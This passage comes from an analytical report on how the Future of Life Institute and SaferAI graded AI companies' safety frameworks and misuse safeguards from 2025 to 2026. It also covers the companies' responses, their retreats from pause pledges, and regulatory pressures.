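OpenAI also said that testers need its approval to publish what they find before release, and that it has the final say over what goes into a system card. Some evidence suggests that it uses these powers sparingly. METR tested GPT-5's ability to work on its own and published its findings after OpenAI had reviewed them. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions.

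xAI's answers changed between the two editions. In the summer it said it had commissioned no outside tests of Grok 3 for dangerous capabilities. It counted four technical safety staff, one of whom worked on immediate protections such as preventing jailbreaks. The other three divided their time between long-term research and improvements such as safety classifiers. In the winter it said it had commissioned outside tests of Grok 4, but the published answer names no tester, so nobody can ask one what it found.

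Google DeepMind said that outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5 for CBRN and other risks, and named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among its testers. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company gave testers the model without the filters relevant to their field. Testing without filters is a sensible way to find dangerous abilities that a filter might hide, but it can't show whether the filter would stop an attacker, so the answer did not fill the gap in the Deep Think card.

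Anthropic mostly referred the institute to documents it had already published, but pointed out that its policy requires it to notify the US government when a model needs ASL-3 or stronger safeguards. OpenAI and xAI said they had no written policy requiring them to tell any outside authority when a model exceeds the risk they consider acceptable.

The survey thus revealed who tests the companies' models and on what terms. The institute did not ask how often the safeguards fail.

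### Disputing the grades

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both published results on July 17, 2025. TIME's coverage and The Guardian's *AI firms ‘unprepared’ for dangers of building human-level systems, report warns* (2025) carried an objection from only one of the four companies, Google DeepMind, whose spokesperson said that the reports "don't take into account all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts". Anthropic did not immediately reply to TIME. The Guardian also approached OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI but printed no reply from them.

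Google DeepMind's objection is fair against SaferAI, which read only safety frameworks, but much weaker against the institute, which had invited the company a month earlier to supply missing information and received no answer. The spokesperson also didn't name any work the graders had overlooked.

The replies were milder in December. OpenAI said that it built strong safeguards and tested its models with independent experts, and Google DeepMind pointed to its safety framework (Davies, 2025, *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches'*). Neither company contested a grade or answered a particular criticism. xAI sent Reuters the words "Legacy media lies", apparently as an automated response (Kachwala, 2025, *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows*).

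Anthropic made no statement in any of these articles. Its silence is only weak evidence of indifference, because it had begun answering the survey and, with the best grade, had the least reason to complain.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported an objection to the summer 2026 results from only one company, Mistral, a French developer that the institute had graded for the first time and placed last. Mistral publishes its models' weights, and it argued that the index penalises this approach, which lets businesses build in the safety controls that suit them. That argument has some force for a bank or a hospital but little for misuse, because a person who wants help with a weapon can download the same weights and leave the controls out.

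### What became of the 2025 criticisms

Five of the criticisms from 2025 are specific enough to trace in later documents. The table gives the date of the latest evidence on each.

| Criticism | Repaired? | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind gave almost no detail about Deep Think's safeguards | No clear repair | June 2026 |
| xAI did not define its "filters" | Partly, in November 2025 | November 2025 |
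| OpenAI did not say which attackers its security could stop | Not in its survey answers | November 2025 |
| Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard | Not by late 2025; unclear since | February 2026, when a new policy took effect |
| Companies set few measurable targets | No | June 2026 |

Google DeepMind has revised its framework since the Deep Think card came out, and by June 2026 the framework also covered manipulation, misalignment and the company's internal use of its models. Covering more risks is an improvement, but it doesn't show what a filter blocks or how well it works. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute still rated the quality of Google DeepMind's risk assessments slightly below that of Anthropic's and OpenAI's because its model cards were less detailed.

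xAI made the clearest repair when it briefly described its filters in the Grok 4.1 model card, about three months after Stein-Perlman's complaint. A better description leaves open when xAI would have to strengthen them, however. In 2026 the institute's reviewers found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about releasing a model, and they called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding".

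In a free-text box in the winter survey, OpenAI described its security work as including a bug bounty, a policy for outsiders who find vulnerabilities, and grants for cybersecurity research. These measures are useful, but OpenAI still didn't say which attackers they would stop. The institute said in 2026 that it couldn't assess what companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it.

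SaferAI and Stein-Perlman both criticized the exclusion of insiders from Anthropic's security standard. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, told TIME that changing the commitment days before releasing the Claude 4 models was "very bad process", and the change was part of the reason SaferAI gave Anthropic a lower score in July 2025 than in October 2024. The criticism made no difference that year, and in the winter survey Anthropic still cited version 2.2 of its policy, which contains the exclusion. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026, but the institute's recommendations to the company that summer don't mention insiders, so they don't indicate whether the issue was resolved.

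The institute asked all four companies for measurable thresholds in December 2025. Seven months later it repeated the request to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told xAI to tie its thresholds to binding safeguards, and called the shortage of numbers a weakness that had persisted through earlier editions. Its reviewers were concerned mainly with the level of danger that triggers stronger safeguards. In its narrower complaint about safeguard targets, SaferAI wanted figures such as the jailbreak success rate a company would tolerate. The 2026 findings are therefore only indirect evidence that companies had failed to supply those figures.

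SaferAI had found outside verification almost entirely missing from the frameworks, and written commitments to it later improved somewhat. By mid-2026, Anthropic's framework provided for third parties to check whether the company follows its own procedures and for outsiders to review its risk reports. However, reviewers wrote that Anthropic's safety evaluations had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint".

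Evidence from human uplift trials became scarcer. In these trials, researchers measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, which indicates how strong the safeguards need to be. In December 2025 the institute criticised Anthropic for leaving such a trial out of its latest round of tests. By the following summer, no company had run one on the flagship model the institute was grading.

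### The summer 2026 grades

The institute published its fourth index in July 2026, using evidence gathered up to June 3. The scores of the top three companies had barely changed since the winter, while xAI's fell by almost half.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety Frameworks | Current Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | C+ to B- | C+ to B- |
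| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+, unchanged | C- to C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C+ to C | C, unchanged |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D+ to D | F, unchanged |

OpenAI's overall grade is slightly uncertain because the institute lists it as a C in its tables and a C+ in its text. A C+ is worth 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02 if the institute rounds down. Either way, its score changed by only 0.03.

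The institute kept 35 indicators from the winter and added two, both to Current Harms. One covers serious incidents involving a company's products and how the company handled them, and the other covers military use of its models. The domain was already a poor measure of misuse safeguards, and these additions made it a worse one, so Anthropic's rise to a B- doesn't show that its classifiers improved. Reviewers praised Anthropic's benchmark results and its refusal to allow uses such as domestic surveillance, but criticised its military work.

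The institute mentioned Anthropic's classifiers under Existential Safety, the domain about controlling extremely capable future systems. It listed them among several companies' constructive attempts, which panellists judged "entirely inadequate" for that purpose. That judgement is little evidence of whether the classifiers can stop someone from getting help with a biological weapon today.

Two further changes make it harder to compare editions. The panel shrank from eight reviewers to seven, as two left and one joined. The institute also asked companies more precise questions about their financial and other ties to outside testers, which should help reviewers judge how independent the testers are. Either change could shift a grade slightly, but they are unlikely to explain a fall as large as xAI's.

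### Weaker promises to pause

The most serious finding in the 2026 index is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause. A commitment to stop until misuse safeguards are good enough gives a company a strong reason to improve them, and without it the company can continue even after finding them inadequate.

Reviewers most criticised Anthropic's retreat from its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a comprehensive rewrite, took effect on February 24, 2026, according to Anthropic's page on the policy. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). One of the institute's reviewers wrote that this retreat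 had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

By mid-2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could already relax their protections if competitors did less, so the retreat is less sudden than it sounds. In 2026 the institute again cited OpenAI's clause allowing this, and found that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments made in earlier versions of its framework.

One argument for making a pause conditional is that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. For misuse, this argument depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. If a rival already sells an equally capable model without safeguards, one company's pause protects almost nobody. But if the company that ought to pause has the most capable model, attackers may get help from it that no competitor offers. A rule based on the company's lead partly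 allows for this, though a company with a small lead, or none, may still offer help that attackers can't get from better-guarded rivals.

By June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. All three made this conditional on several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that outsiders could verify. The institute objected that nobody had defined what would start such a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

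Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from C+ to B- in the same edition. Reviewers found its new document the most detailed of the nine companies', with clearer definitions, risk tiers and outside reviews. These strengths evidently outweighed the lost pledge. A reader who saw only the letter grades would conclude that Anthropic had strengthened its commitments.

### Ratings and other pressures

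Max Tegmark, the institute's president, believes the index is having an effect. In *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), he said that the industry had begun to take the index more seriously, citing the number of companies answering the survey and Google's openness about its whistleblower policy. In July 2026 he told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He may know of such discussions, but he gave no details, and he has an interest in the index's success.

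Tegmark's whistleblowing example shows a limited effect. The institute asked Google DeepMind 16 questions about whistleblowing, and the company answered some of them, so the survey very probably prompted that disclosure. But by June 2026, only two of the nine companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblower policy. Anthropic is a better example for Tegmark. It gave the institute details of its policy in the winter, promised a public version soon, and had published one by the summer, though California's SB-53, which includes protections for whistleblowers, may have contributed. Neither case involves a safeguard against misuse.

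The timing of the main safeguard disclosures also suggests that the scorecards did not have a large effect. Anthropic published its two reports in May 2025, before either of that summer's scorecards. OpenAI released the ChatGPT Agent card the day the scorecards came out, so it must have written the card earlier. These were the two fullest accounts of misuse safeguards that year, and the July grades can't have caused them. Earlier editions of the scorecards might have had some influence, but both companies' policies already called for stronger protections once a model might be dangerous enough.

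xAI's disclosures fit the theory better. The company published a model card and a new framework in August, about a month after the July results. But journalists had already been asking where the model card was, and xAI had owed a final framework since it issued a draft in February. Its release of the card in August could have been a response to any of these pressures, or to none.

Google DeepMind also faced pressure from politicians. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused it of a breach of trust over its late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). When the company described its outside testers in the institute's survey that autumn, it linked to TIME's article on the complaint. The company evidently had the dispute in mind, which may have done as much as the index to persuade it to take part.

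Legal duties probably explain more of the changes to frameworks than the scorecards do. The European Union released its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI on July 10, 2025, a week before that summer's scorecards. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. California then passed the first American law requiring leading AI companies to disclose safety information about catastrophic risks. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute itself observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as deadlines in the United States and Europe approached.

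Governments, unlike graders, can also order a developer to suspend a particular model. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos system with added safeguards. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. Developers deciding how much to spend on safeguards have more reason to worry about such an order than about a grade of C+.

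The scorecards and the laws may also reinforce each other. For its 2026 edition, the institute gave reviewers a list of the relevant provisions in the European code and in state laws from California, New York and Illinois, but let them decide how much these should count. A grader can publicize a weak or missing commitment, and a regulator may later be able to act on it. The Illinois law, SB 315, requires independent audits, which would address a criticism graders had been making with little success.

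Research on other industries gives some reason to expect ratings to improve companies' behavior. *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) examined several hundred companies that received environmental ratings. Those with poor ratings later improved their environmental performance more than other companies did, especially in heavily regulated industries and where improvement was cheap.

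SaferAI's early results look similar. Between October 2024 and July 2025, xAI rose from 0% to 18% and Meta from 14% to 22%, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which had started higher, both fell. Some of these changes occurred because SaferAI had made its method more detailed. Campos told Semafor that at first the companies "weren't even writing down their plans" and that doing so was a big step for many of them. A company that starts from zero can gain points by publishing almost any framework, and many developers had pledged at a 2024 summit in Seoul to write one. xAI's score slipped to 16% when SaferAI later reviewed its August framework.

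The best test of a grader's influence is whether a developer changes a practice that the grader asks about repeatedly. OpenAI answered the institute's questions about the timing of outside testing but did not change the practice. In June 2025 the company told the institute that its staff were already using o3 widely before outside testers finished examining it. It gave the same answer about GPT-5 that winter. In 2026 the institute found that OpenAI's outside testing still ended after a period of broad internal use, and recommended that the company assess the risks before such use.
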